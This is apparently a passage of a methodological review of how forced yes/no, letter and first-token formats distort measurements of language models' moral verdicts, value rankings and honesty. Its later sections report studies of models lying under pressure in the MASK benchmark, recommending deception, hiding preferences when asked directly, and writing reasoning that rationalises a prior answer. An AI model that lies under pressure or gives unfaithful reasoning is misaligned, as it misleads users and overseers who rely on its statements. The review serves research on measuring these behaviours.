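The graded ratings are necessary because yes-or-no answers alone give only two ratios. In log-odds, the average of the two answers is θ/s and half their difference is m/s. In the first row, the log-odds are 2 and −1, so the average is 0.5 (0.1/0.2) and half the difference is 1.5 (0.3/0.2). These ratios can't distinguish a strong push on a model that responds gradually from a weak push on one that responds sharply.

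For the same reason, a bias near zero can mean different things. GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning was close to undecided on 17 of 18 dilemmas, where a push should show most clearly, yet its word offset was only −0.03. Huang calls the model robust, but that covers only the word and position effects, since the model had the +0.22 pull towards affirming when it answered with letters. Gemini 3 Flash was nearly undecided on three dilemmas, so its firm views on the rest may have hidden large offsets. Claude Opus 5 with maximum reasoning answered so decisively (s = 0.03) that the experiment could hardly measure its offset.

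Huang tested the curve by predicting how Haiku 4.5 would respond to ten new dilemmas. The overall predictions were close, with a predicted word bias of −0.44 against an observed −0.49, and a predicted position bias of −0.37 against an observed −0.32. For position, though, the average from the old dilemmas predicted the new average better than the curve did. Predictions for individual dilemmas were poor, with correlations of 0.20 for the word effect and 0.39 for position, so the curve can't be used to predict which verdicts a format will flip.

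A different kind of experiment supports the same conclusion. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, had a user object to models' verdicts on 240 short moral stories. A mildly worded objection changed the verdict about 40 percentage points more often on stories where the model's answers had been almost evenly split than on stories where it had always given the same answer. When the models had to reply "yes" or "no", the objection also shifted their answers towards "no", so a yes-or-no format can distort a measure of how easily a model gives in.

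### What reasoning repairs

Asking a model to reason doesn't guarantee that it will. At the low-effort setting, Sonnet 5 wrote no reasoning in 99.1% of calls, and Luna wrote none in 60.5%. Sonnet 4.6 had a budget of 8,000 tokens and typically used seven. A comparison of settings can therefore show no benefit from reasoning just because the models hardly reasoned.

Where models did reason at length, the largest biases shrank. The apparent bias moved towards zero by 0.70 in Sonnet 4.5, 0.31 in Haiku 4.5 and 0.28 in Opus 5. Maximum reasoning cut Sonnet 4.6's position effect from −0.13 to −0.02 but left its bias towards the word largely unchanged. The maximum-reasoning trials took place about two weeks after the others, so a change in the service may have contributed. In GPT-5.4 mini, the apparent bias rose from +0.01 to +0.19 with low reasoning effort, then fell to +0.11 with high effort.

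Luna's apparent bias stayed between −0.07 and −0.09 at every setting, while its pull towards affirming fell from +0.42 to +0.32 and then +0.22. A researcher who only reversed the question would have concluded that reasoning made no difference. These results don't establish whether reasoning also makes forced answers more honest.

### Deciding without "yes" or "no"

Huang also removed the code and had the models state in their own words what they would do in the same dilemmas. A separate language model then recorded which of the two courses the model chose in each reply, a step Huang calls transcription. Because the transcriber might have biases of its own, Huang had models from two families transcribe the replies independently.

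The replies were easy to classify. Across 21 configurations and 23,035 replies, both transcribers found a commitment to one course of action in 97.5%. They agreed on 99.3% of the replies that both scored, and all 159 disagreements were about whether a reply had committed to a course, not which one. Reversing the order in which a transcriber saw the two courses changed none of 2,257 verdicts.

The choices also matched the graded ratings. For each configuration, Huang correlated the stance in free text with θ across the dilemmas and found a median correlation of 0.87. The correlation between free text and the average of the balanced yes-or-no forms was also 0.87. Researchers can thus recover much the same ordering of dilemmas without free text by reversing both the question and the options and averaging the answers. Averaging works less well for a model like Sonnet 4.5. If it says "no" more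 than 95% of the time, the bias cancels out, but few answers are left to show differences between dilemmas.

Huang concludes that the distortion comes from forcing models to express a decision through a code of words, letters and positions, not from asking them to decide. The evidence that the code distorts verdicts is strong. Changing the code while keeping the dilemma the same changed the verdicts, and when the models had no code to use, their choices agreed closely with ratings that involved no yes-or-no answer.

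The experiment doesn't fully support the second half of the claim. One of the free-text prompts told the model that it had to decide and asked for a single course of action, so the high rate of commitment is partly a result of following instructions. None of the reported comparisons offered "I have no preference" as an acceptable reply, although the models in Mahajan and colleagues' study often chose neutral replies when they could. The correlation with graded ratings can't rule out an effect of forcing either, because it would stay the same if having to decide shifted every stance by the same amount, such as 0.2 towards the cost-benefit course.

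The experiment therefore justifies a narrower recommendation, that when a model has to choose between two courses of action, it is better to let it describe its choice and have a separate coder classify the answer. This result is more encouraging than what Röttger and colleagues found with political questionnaires, where free-text answers often contradicted those chosen from a list. But each dilemma had two clear courses of action, whereas an essay on taxation can reach many different conclusions.

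The evidence also has weaknesses. These dilemmas may have been in the models' training data, because the materials were already public, and no comparison uses more than 18 of them. Huang left out two about vets because some models refused to answer. For Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, the program that read the answers could interpret only 81% of those in the main yes-or-no test, and the +0.04 comes from just 11 dilemmas. Huang is the paper's only author and checked the difficult transcriptions alone.

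Finally, a model can change while its name stays the same. When Huang repeated identical prompts three to fourteen days later, Luna gave the same answer only 85.6% of the time, compared with 97.5% for Haiku 4.5 and 98.8% for Sonnet 4.5 after two to four weeks. Some of this inconsistency is ordinary sampling randomness, but randomness is a poor explanation for the change Himmelreich found in GPT-4o, whose rate of "yes" answers to the same trolley question fell from 30% to 14% in nine days with no change in version number.

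## Forced trade-offs and the preference rankings built from them

Each of Huang's dilemmas shows which of two actions a model picks, but not how strongly the model prefers it. To measure that, researchers have models pick one outcome from each of thousands of pairs, then use the choices to place every outcome on one scale.

The best-known example is *Utility Engineering*, by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025). They wrote 500 short descriptions of events, from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid impact that devastates the Earth. They showed 23 models two events at a time, asked which state of the world each model would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They concluded that models have coherent value systems, and that GPT-4o values lives in some countries far more than lives in others.

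### From choices to a scale

The method goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who published it in 1927. It assumes that each outcome has a utility, a number for how much the chooser values it, which varies randomly around an average. The chooser picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment. If outcomes x and y have average utilities μx and μy and variances σx² and σy², and the variation is normal and independent, then

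P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Suppose every variance is 0.5, so that the square root is 1. A model chooses a 10% fall in global poverty over a kayak 84% of the time, and 69% of the time it chooses the kayak over $10. Because Φ(1) = 0.84 and Φ(0.5) = 0.69, the fall in poverty must be 1 unit above the kayak, and the kayak 0.5 above the $10. If we put the $10 at 0, the kayak is at 0.5 and the fall in poverty at 1.5. Since Φ(1.5) = 0.93, the model should choose the fall in poverty 93% of the time when the alternative is the $10, a comparison that wasn't used to build the scale. The three outcomes fit on one scale if it does, but not if it usually takes the $10.

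The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary, so scores of 1.5 for the fall in poverty and 0.5 for a kayak don't mean that the fall in poverty is worth three kayaks.

With 500 outcomes, there are 124,750 possible pairs. Mazeika and colleagues used 8,965 of them, concentrating on outcomes that seemed close in utility. They asked about each pair 20 times, ten times in each order, and used the answers to estimate the average and variance of each outcome's utility. They then tested these estimates on randomly chosen pairs they had left out.

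### Coherence that grows with capability

The scale correctly predicted GPT-4o's more frequent choice in 92.0% of the held-out pairs, compared with 50.3% for a program that answered at random. On average, GPT-4o gave 90.3% of its answers on a pair to the same outcome. The random program averaged 58.7%, above 50% because 20 coin flips rarely split exactly in half. Across models, the scale's accuracy rose with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge (correlation 0.76). The largest models hardly ever preferred one outcome to a second, the second to a third and the third to the first. The researchers put the rate of such cycles below 1%, whereas coin flips would produce one in a quarter of all triples.

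These results rule out random answering, but they are weaker evidence about close comparisons. Most randomly chosen pairs of outcomes are far apart, such as a kayak and an asteroid impact. If a scale predicted 84% of pairs perfectly and the model chose at random on the other 16%, overall accuracy would still be 92%. High accuracy across 500 varied outcomes therefore doesn't establish that a model has stable preferences between similar ones, such as saving people in two different countries.

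Mazeika and colleagues also tried translating the questions into six other languages, adding typing errors, changing the option labels and putting the questions after long software engineering logs. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini produced similar utilities each time. All of these versions kept the forced choice, so they can't show how forcing a choice affects the answers. A more informative test used open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a burning museum, and the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. This is evidence that the utilities aren't purely a product of the letters "A" and "B", although the model still had to pick one painting.

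Models could also express neutrality indirectly in the forced format. Given a choice between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered "A" whichever came first. It chose the money when offered $10,000 and the car when offered $1,000. Averaging over the two orders turns "always A" into an even split, and this made the scale better at predicting held-out choices. The researchers conclude that "always A" is a learned way of expressing indifference. The experiments on yes-or-no verdicts suggest a simpler explanation, that a bias towards one letter decides the answer whenever the model's preference is too weak to overcome it. If so, a model that always answers "A" may have a weak preference or none.

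### Ten American lives for one Japanese life

To compare lives, the researchers offered different numbers of people saved in different countries and fitted a curve for each country:

U(N) = a ln N + b

Here N is the number of people saved, a is how steeply utility rises with that number, and b is the country's starting level of utility. An exchange rate is the number of lives in one country that has the same utility as one life in another. For GPT-4o, about ten American lives equalled one Japanese life. The model also ranked American lives below Chinese ones and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones. Mazeika and colleagues say it may deny any such preference when asked directly.

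Because of the logarithm, even a weak preference can produce an exchange rate of ten to one. If two countries have the same slope a and their curves are a distance d apart, the exchange rate is e^(d/a). The table shows three invented models that all have an exchange rate of 10, again with the square root in Thurstone's formula set to 1.

| Slope a | Gap d between the countries | Chooses the Japanese life over one American life | Chooses ten American lives over one American life |
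|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.30 | 99% | 99% |
| 0.25 | 0.58 | 72% | 72% |
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 59% | 59% |

The last two columns match because, at this exchange rate, saving one Japanese person instead of one American adds as much utility as saving ten Americans instead of one. The exchange rate alone can't show whether a model has a strong bias, like the one in the top row, or has a slight bias and hardly responds to the number of people saved, like the one in the bottom row. Hardly responding to the number of people saved is also a serious fault, but a different one from strong bias.

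The question is also ambiguous. The prompt describes the two options as "observations about the state of the world", so a model could treat them as two pieces of news rather than as a decision about whom to save. The value of news depends on what one already believes. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge this, giving the example of a model that gives little weight to news that cancer has been cured because it thinks this has already happened. They say they found little distortion in practice. A question that stated who would die under each option would still test a trade-off more directly.

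### The same question with a neutral answer

*Randomness, Not Representation* tested whether the lack of a neutral answer had produced the ranking of countries. GPT-4o compared lives in the same 11 countries, with every pair presented in both orders and three repetitions. On a four-point scale with no midpoint, it favoured some countries over others, as in the original study. On a five-point scale with "No preference" as the midpoint, it chose that option for every pair, so all 11 countries received the same score.

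The result is striking, but it comes from one model that is now obsolete. The study averaged ratings instead of calculating exchange rates, so it doesn't show how the ten-to-one figure would change. The averages for 11 countries would also differ a little by chance, so finding a ranking on the four-point scale means less than finding the same ranking each time.

### A near-tie or a polite escape?

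One explanation is that GPT-4o is nearly indifferent between lives in different countries. When it is forced to choose, something slight, such as the associations of a country's name, decides each answer, and the average of many such answers looks like a hierarchy. If so, "No preference" is the accurate answer, and the forced format exaggerates a difference that otherwise doesn't matter. Forced verdicts on moral dilemmas were also least reliable when models were almost undecided.

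This explanation doesn't fully account for the ranking. Mazeika and colleagues swapped the order of the options, so a fully indifferent model would have chosen each one equally often. GPT-4o must have consistently favoured particular countries and not just a letter, which is itself a small leaning. The remaining disagreement is about how large that leaning is and whether it affects anything besides forced choices.

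The other explanation is that the neutral option hides the leaning. Developers train chatbots to treat people equally, and "No preference" is the respectable answer to a question about whose lives matter more. A model might give that answer as a rule, even if it would favour some countries in other contexts. The lack of exceptions fits a rule at least as well as it fits 55 separate judgements that two countries are equal. Neutral answers can be misleading in human surveys too, where some respondents chose a middle option because they had no opinion.

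Researchers could separate these explanations by keeping the neutral option and changing the numbers. Suppose GPT-4o can save ten Americans, save one Japanese person or say "No preference". A model that values the lives equally should save the ten Americans. A model with a real exchange rate of ten American lives to one Japanese life should say "No preference". A model that follows a rule against comparing nationalities should also say "No preference", and should still say it when the choice is between 1,000 people and one.

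A second test would avoid comparisons. Researchers could describe the same disaster in many separate conversations, changing only the country, and ask the model how much of a relief budget to spend on it. This format offers no neutral option and doesn't force a choice that could distort the answer. If spending followed the forced ranking after allowing for real differences such as local costs, that would be good evidence of a hidden leaning. Equal spending would suggest that the ranking affects only the model's answers to the questionnaire.

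### What neutral answers do to agreement

Mahajan and colleagues provide indirect evidence on what neutral answers mean. They ranked 16 values for each model, once from its stated preferences and once from the preferences revealed by its choices in 3,000 dilemmas. The two rankings agreed much better when models could stay neutral in stating their values but still had to choose in the dilemmas.

We should expect this result if models give neutral answers to near-ties. Forced answers to near-ties are mostly noise, so leaving them out gives a ranking that better predicts other choices. If the models had real preferences behind their neutral answers, leaving out those comparisons would have discarded useful information, and agreement should have fallen. So for these values, a model that answers "equal preference" usually seems to have little or no preference. The same may not hold for nationality.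 Few people would object to a model that puts truthfulness before privacy, so a model has much less reason to hide that preference than a preference between nationalities.

The result also partly supports the use of forced choices. The dilemmas still gave models only two courses of action, but their choices matched the preferences they had stated when they were free to stay neutral. The match was closer in more capable models, with a correlation of 0.58 between agreement and a general capability index across 16 models. When both tasks forced a choice, agreement was not significantly related to capability.

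Agreement collapsed when models could stay neutral in the dilemmas too, but too few decisive answers remained to show that the models act against their stated values. If a model took a side in only 2% of the dilemmas, its ranking of 16 values would depend on 60 choices. Mahajan and colleagues kept only decisive answers because ties would have made the rankings hard to compare, but they recommend that future work treat neutrality as information. A model that repeatedly answers "equal preference" reports that two values are close, and a scale like Thurstone's could represent that closeness.

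They also tried giving each model its own stated ranking as an instruction before it faced the dilemmas. This made choices agree more with the ranking in a few small models, but often made them agree less, including in every Claude model they tested.

### Do models work harder for outcomes they rank highly?

If a ranking reflects a model's preferences, the model might work harder to bring about the outcomes at the top. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven language models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. They first fitted Thurstone's model to each language model's choices about religions, animals, countries and policies. The resulting scales predicted held-out choices with an average accuracy of 94.4%, slightly better than Mazeika and colleagues' result for GPT-4o. Some of that accuracy may be due to the options in three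 of the four subjects, which combined a group with a number of lives saved, because choices are easy to predict when a model prefers saving more lives.

Each model then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. In the prompt, each piece was a competition entry, and a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if it won. The model did each task twice, once for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and once for an outcome from the bottom third. Three other language models compared the two entries without seeing the outcomes.

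| Difference between the two prompts | Entry expected to be better | How often it won |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranked high or low | High-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| With or without a plea for a strong effort | With the plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | "World-class" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome or no stated outcome | No stated outcome | 59.5% |

The 51.2% is indistinguishable from chance, and its margin of error rules out an advantage of more than about 4 points. A preferred outcome didn't clearly improve the writing in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, while the plea for effort did in 25. So the models could write better, and the judges could tell when they did. A larger gap in utility between the two outcomes made no difference, and neither did letting the models reason before writing essays. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 people didn't produce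 better work than a competition with nothing at stake.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent preferences in forced choices are not evidence that the preferences motivate a model. Their experiment supports this well for writing quality, but it doesn't show that the preferences have no effect on decisions. A conscientious human translator works as carefully for a charity they don't care about as for one they love, and developers train models to do good work for everyone. The models may also have doubted that any sponsor existed. Their work did get worse when the outcomes were harmful, but training to avoid harm could explain that without the preference ranking. Zhou and Ackerman also note that they didn't test the most capable models.

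### One ranking or several?

Thurstone's method assumes that choices reflect a single ranking plus noise. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested that assumption on seven open-weight models. The models had to choose which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two American cities had more people, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life.

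The test uses a rule called strong stochastic transitivity. If a model chooses A over B and B over C at least half the time, it should choose A over C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. The models broke this rule more often than noise could explain, even with the wording and order of the question fixed. GPT-OSS 20B, for instance, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

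A single ranking with noise can break this rule if some items are noisier than others, so Chawla and colleagues go too far when they present the violations as evidence against any such ranking. Mazeika and colleagues gave each outcome its own variance. Suppose A has an average utility of 1 and a standard deviation of 3, while B and C have averages of 0.5 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.1. The model will choose A over B 57% of the time, B over C almost always, and A over C only 63% of the time, which breaks the rule even though there is only one ranking. A full cycle like the one with the athlete is stronger evidence, because Thurstone's model can't produce one however the variances differ.

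The researchers' explanation is that a model switches between several consistent rankings. Suppose it follows the order A, B, C a third of the time, B, C, A a third of the time, and C, A, B the rest. It will then choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. An election can produce the same cycle even when each voter's ranking is consistent. In most cases, a statistical model with up to five rankings predicted held-out choices at least as well as one with a single ranking. In the runaway car scenario, the effective number of rankings ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B.

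A model can produce several rankings without holding several sets of values, since the same pattern appeared on questions of fact. For four of the seven models, it took more than one ranking to describe their choices about city populations. DeepSeek-R1 14B's main ranking placed Denver 41st of 50 cities, while two others, which together accounted for 41% of its choices, placed it third, which reflects confusion about Denver rather than conflicting values. The researchers also acknowledge that correlated errors could look like several rankings, and that nobody has independently checked the rankings they inferred.

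These findings are compatible with the 92% accuracy for GPT-4o, because one ranking can predict the usual choice in most pairs and still fail systematically in the rest. But if a model does switch between rankings, the average ranking may be one it rarely follows in any single conversation.

### What coherence can show

Coherent forced choices show that a model can sort outcomes consistently along some dimension, but not that the model values that dimension. Both Gemma models in Chawla and colleagues' study sorted cities by population with a single ranking, which doesn't mean they value large cities. When asked which outcome is preferable, a model might likewise be sorting by what most people would prefer, or by what it has learned an assistant should say.

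Models can also produce consistent preferences that aren't their own. When Mazeika and colleagues had a language model answer as various American politicians, the utilities it gave as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while those it gave as Sanders and as Donald Trump had a correlation of only 0.13. A correlation of 0.98 would be impossible if either set of answers were mostly noise, so the same model can generate several orderly value systems on request. The one it gives without a role may be special because users meet it by default, but not because it is orderly.

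Calling a ranking a value is justified only if the ranking also predicts other behavior. Zhou and Ackerman cite 2026 work by Katarina Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences matched their donation advice and some of their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on their task performance. A forced ranking of countries could therefore matter when someone asks a model where to donate, even if it doesn't affect the quality of the model's essays.

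## Honesty when a model must answer at once

A model that gives a false answer may be mistaken, or it may be saying something it doesn't believe. A model is accurate if its beliefs match the facts, and honest if its statements match its beliefs. Suppose a speechwriter wants a low figure for the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%, and a model writes "9%". The model is honest but inaccurate if it believes the rate was 9%, and dishonest if it believes the rate was 11.4%. The reply is the same either way, so researchers can't measure honesty without first finding out what the model believes.

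### How MASK establishes a belief

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, tested 30 models on 1,500 situations that give a model a reason to say something false, such as a request for a misleading press statement. Each situation concerns one proposition with a blank to fill, either with "was" or "was not" or with a number. In separate conversations without the pressure, the researchers asked the model about the same proposition three times, and added two indirect questions about related details if the proposition was yes-or-no. Another language model then worked out how each reply filled the blank. If the answers given without pressure were consistent, they counted as the model's belief, and a pressured statement that contradicted them counted as a lie. If they were inconsistent, the model was counted as having "no belief", so its pressured statement could not count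 as a lie.

These belief questions also constrain the answer. Ren and colleagues state no length limit, but each question asks for a single value, and the judge ignores non-committal phrases like "some people say". A model with a credence of 0.6 that answers "yes" every time therefore appears to have a firm belief. Asking three times reveals random variation but not a steady bias, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5's habit of answering "no" to Huang's dilemmas. Even random answers to a yes-or-no question would all match in a quarter of cases, though the indirect questions are a harder test.

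Ren and colleagues checked the procedure in two ways. They labelled 150 examples by hand and agreed with the automatic verdict on 86.4%. They also followed up GPT-4o's pressured replies with a question that released it from its role, and treated a reply beginning "Answer: No" as an admission of lying. The follow-up replies matched the automatic verdict in 83.6% of the clear cases. This second check also relies on a forced answer, so it may share a bias with the belief questions.

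The honesty score is the percentage of cases in which a model doesn't lie, so a model can also score well by being evasive or having no consistent belief.

| Model | Honest | Lied | Neither | Honesty score | Accuracy of beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% | 73.4% | 82.2% |
| GPT-4o | 21.8% | 44.5% | 33.7% | 55.5% | 78.6% |
| Grok 2 | 14.2% | 63.0% | 22.8% | 37.0% | 72.5% |
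| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9% | 13.1% | 73.0% | 86.9% | 23.0% |

Llama 3.2 1B has the best honesty score of the models tested, although it gave an honest answer in only 13.9% of cases. This gap between the score and the rate of honest answers also affects the finding that models trained with more computing power had lower honesty scores (a correlation of −0.60). That correlation weakened when the researchers left out cases without a consistent belief. Forcing models to answer definitively would change the scores again, because every evasive reply would become either an honest statement or a lie.

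Whether a model lies seems to depend more on the situation than on chance. When the researchers ran each pressure prompt ten times, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied at least once on 42.1% of the prompts. If it had been equally likely to lie on every prompt, the figure would have been about 95%.

Because MASK checks one proposition per situation, it can miss a lie about something else. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) reports low agreement between MASK's labels and those of a language model that read the whole conversation. The language model often found lies in replies that MASK had labelled honest. This matters less for comparing models, MASK's main purpose, than for identifying individual lies.

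The models in the table are old, but some newer ones do no better than GPT-4o. *Lies We Can See* (2026) describes a rerun of MASK's public questions in which Gemma 4 26B scored 55 and Kimi K2.5 scored 58. GPT-5, however, scored high.

### Honesty with and without reasoning

*Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Google DeepMind researchers, compares immediate answers with considered ones, which MASK doesn't do. It uses dilemmas in which being honest means losing something. In one, a manager praises the user for an analysis that a teammate produced. The user can correct the manager and lose a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000, or accept the praise.

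The researchers tested six open-weight models, with 4 to 30 billion parameters, and Gemini 3 Flash. They got immediate answers through first-token evaluation, which they call token-forcing. In the other condition, the open-weight models first wrote 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences of reasoning, or reasoning with no set length, and were then prompted for a decision.

When token-forcing made the models answer at once, they favoured the honest option about 80% of the time, and less often when being honest meant giving up more. They were more likely to choose it after reasoning, and longer reasoning generally had a larger effect. Reasoning also made Gemini 3 Flash more honest, but its length made almost no difference.

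Part of this effect comes from the instruction to reason rather than the content of the reasoning. Yuan and colleagues also forced an answer at the end of each sentence of reasoning. In cases where reasoning changed the answer to the honest option, the instruction had often changed it before the model wrote any reasoning.

Another part of the gain in honesty comes from the order of the options. The models tended to choose whichever option came last, and reasoning weakened this tendency. That alone would raise honesty when the deceptive option came last and lower it when the honest option came last. Honesty rose in nearly all comparisons with either order, but it rose more when the deceptive option came last, so the order bias explains only some of the gain.

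The experiment measures whether a model recommends deception, not whether it misreports a belief. A model that advises the user to accept the praise may be giving its sincere opinion, which would make it honest in MASK's sense. The recommended lie may also be kind. In another dilemma, a babysitter who let a vegetarian couple's child eat a chicken sandwich can either admit this or claim to have eaten the sandwich. Gemma 3 27B recommended the lie, mainly to protect the child from the parents' anger.

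People seem to respond to time pressure the opposite way. Yuan and colleagues cite experiments by Valerio Capraro and others, published in 2017 and 2019, in which people playing deception games were more honest when they had to answer quickly. But the comparison is loose, because those players were themselves deciding whether to deceive someone, while the models were giving advice and had nothing to lose.

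### Are deceptive answers less stable?

Yuan and colleagues propose a geometric explanation. A model's internal state is a long list of numbers, which we can picture as a point in space. They suggest that the points that lead to deceptive answers lie in small, scattered regions, and that reasoning moves the state around until it ends up in the larger region that leads to honest answers.

Three changes each reversed deceptive answers much more often than honest ones: rewording the dilemmas, drawing new samples of reasoning, and adding random noise to the model's internal activity as it reasoned. With token-forcing, which makes the model answer at once, noise mostly had no effect.

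We should expect this difference from any model that usually answers honestly. Suppose a model's answers don't depend on the dilemma, and each answer independently has an 80% chance of being honest. On the next attempt, 80% of its deceptive answers will flip, compared with 20% of its honest ones. Real models' answers do depend on the dilemma, which makes the expected difference smaller, but flip rates alone can't establish the geometry.

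A more direct test took pairs of internal states that led to the same answer and moved step by step from one to the other. In Gemma 3 12B, the answer stayed the same throughout for all 192 honest pairs and 161 of 192 deceptive pairs. In Olmo 3 7B, it stayed the same for all 294 honest pairs and 146 of 294 deceptive pairs. Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B showed no difference between honest and deceptive pairs until the researchers added noise. The deceptive regions therefore seem fragmented in some models but not all.

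The researchers also tested whether the recommendation can be predicted from the reasoning that precedes it. Gemini 3 Flash read Gemma 3 27B's reasoning, cut off just before the decision, and predicted the recommendation. It was right for about 97% of the texts that ended in honesty and about 53% of those that ended in deception. Because the sample contained equal numbers of each and Gemini predicted deception for only 3% of the honest texts, its predictions of deception were right about 95% of the time (53/56). The text therefore reveals more than Yuan and colleagues suggest when they describe the 53% figure as no better than chance. A reader who assumes honesty unless the text clearly points to deception would produce the same pattern.

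In a second version, the researchers kept the first 1,000 words, which sometimes included the decision. Accuracy on deceptive endings was then 70% to 81% across three models, still lower than on honest endings.

### When the first letter and the written answer disagree

Token-forcing takes the most probable option letter as the model's answer, which assumes that the model would write the same answer. *My Answer is C*, by Xinpeng Wang and colleagues, tested this assumption on six chat models, now obsolete, using 414 survey questions on public issues. The most probable letter differed from the written answer on 66.2% of questions for the smallest Llama 2 model and 13.3% for the largest. Refusals caused many of the mismatches but not all, and some mismatches remained even when the prompt told the model to start with a letter.

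First-token evaluation, like a schema that allows only "Yes" and "No", ignores every other way of starting a reply. If a model usually begins with "Sure", the method may record "C" even though the model nearly always chooses "A" after writing "Sure". The prompt can also easily sway which letter is recorded. When the prompt included a sample question answered with "C", first-token evaluation recorded "C" about 85% of the time for the largest Llama 2 model, while the model's written answers were spread more evenly.

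On questions with known answers, the written reply is usually a better guide than the first token. The smallest Llama 2 model got 41.0% of MMLU's general-knowledge questions right in writing and 34.9% by first token. *Look at the Text* (2024) also reports that written answers were generally more accurate. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) describes a simple remedy, writing the opening of the model's reply so that an option letter comes naturally next. This raised accuracy and substantially reduced the mismatch between first token and written answer, which suggests that much of the problem comes from where researchers read the answer rather than from a conflict between two beliefs.

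A more recent study supports using first-token probabilities. Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, had models simulate survey respondents from 59 countries and found that these probabilities closely matched the options the models chose in their written answers. But both methods used a fixed list of options, so the agreement doesn't show that the models would have expressed the same views in free text.

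Yuan and colleagues' 80% figure may have the same problem. They read the immediate answer right after the dilemma, but the considered answer after a prompt that asked for a decision. That difference could account for some of the apparent gain in honesty.

### Facts a model stores but doesn't state

Even a correctly recorded answer may not reflect everything a model has stored. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measured this by collecting right and wrong answers to each question and checking how well a model ranks them:

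K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs of one right and one wrong answer

The score can come from the model's outputs, such as the probability that the model generates the answer or the probability that it outputs "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. It can also come from a probe that reads the model's internal activity. If the probe gives a higher K than any output-based score, the researchers say the model has hidden knowledge.

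When asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus, Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76, probably because BMW makes an engine called the B58. The probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first. K was on average 40% higher with the probe than with the best outside measure, across about 1,700 questions and three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The gap ranged from 14% for Llama 3 8B to 57% for Gemma 2 9B. On 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

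Hidden knowledge need not be hidden belief, because the probe may pick up information that the model never uses. The researchers trained it on answers already labelled right or wrong. Unused information would fail the "use" criterion that Herrmann and Levinstein set for belief. Letting the probe choose from the 1,000 sampled answers also had little practical benefit, raising accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%.

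Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, found a similar gap in much stronger models without looking inside them. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and gave each model the text leading up to a fact, to see whether it could supply the rest. They then asked four short questions about the fact without that text. Models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro could supply 95% to 98% of the facts. But when the models had to give only the answer, without reasoning, they failed at least one of the four questions on about a quarter to a third of the facts. Calderon and colleagues suggest that "hidden" knowledge may be knowledge that a model needs the right context to recall.

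Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that these models had stored but couldn't recall at once. An immediate wrong answer is therefore weak evidence of a false belief, even on a question that requires no working out.

A fixed list of options can help a model show what it knows. Models had more trouble naming the band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk club (Oasis) than saying where Oasis played its first gig, because the second question follows the order of the source text. This gap disappeared with multiple-choice questions. Gekhman and colleagues also found that asking a model whether a given answer was true revealed more knowledge than measuring the probability that it would write that answer. On factual questions, then, answering without reasoning may hide more of a model's knowledge than choosing from a list does.

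### A truer answer or a more presentable one?

These results may not justify trusting considered answers over immediate ones, because reasoning could make a model's answer easier to defend without bringing it closer to the truth or to what the model believes.

Models sometimes argue for an answer they would have given anyway. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues gave 15 models 4,834 pairs of opposite yes-or-no questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash said that the Ajay River in India is not south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, because India is in the northern hemisphere. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it usually said "no" again, this time arguing that the comparison means little between continents. Such contradictions appeared in 13.5% of pairs for GPT-4o mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet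 with reasoning. Allowing "N/A" as an answer reduced them only slightly in most models, so having to choose "yes" or "no" was not the main cause.

The decision can also come before the reasoning. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained a probe that could predict whether a model would use a tool, in some cases before the model had written any reasoning. When they altered the model's internal activity to reverse the decision, the reasoning often justified the new choice.

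How much a model needs to reason before answering depends on the question. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) interrupted DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B at various points in their reasoning to force an answer. On general-knowledge questions, the forced answer usually matched the final one from the start, long before the written reasoning showed it. On graduate-level science questions, early forced answers were close to chance and improved as the reasoning went on. This suggests that the models needed their reasoning to answer the hard questions, while on the easy ones it was partly performative and an immediate answer would have lost little.

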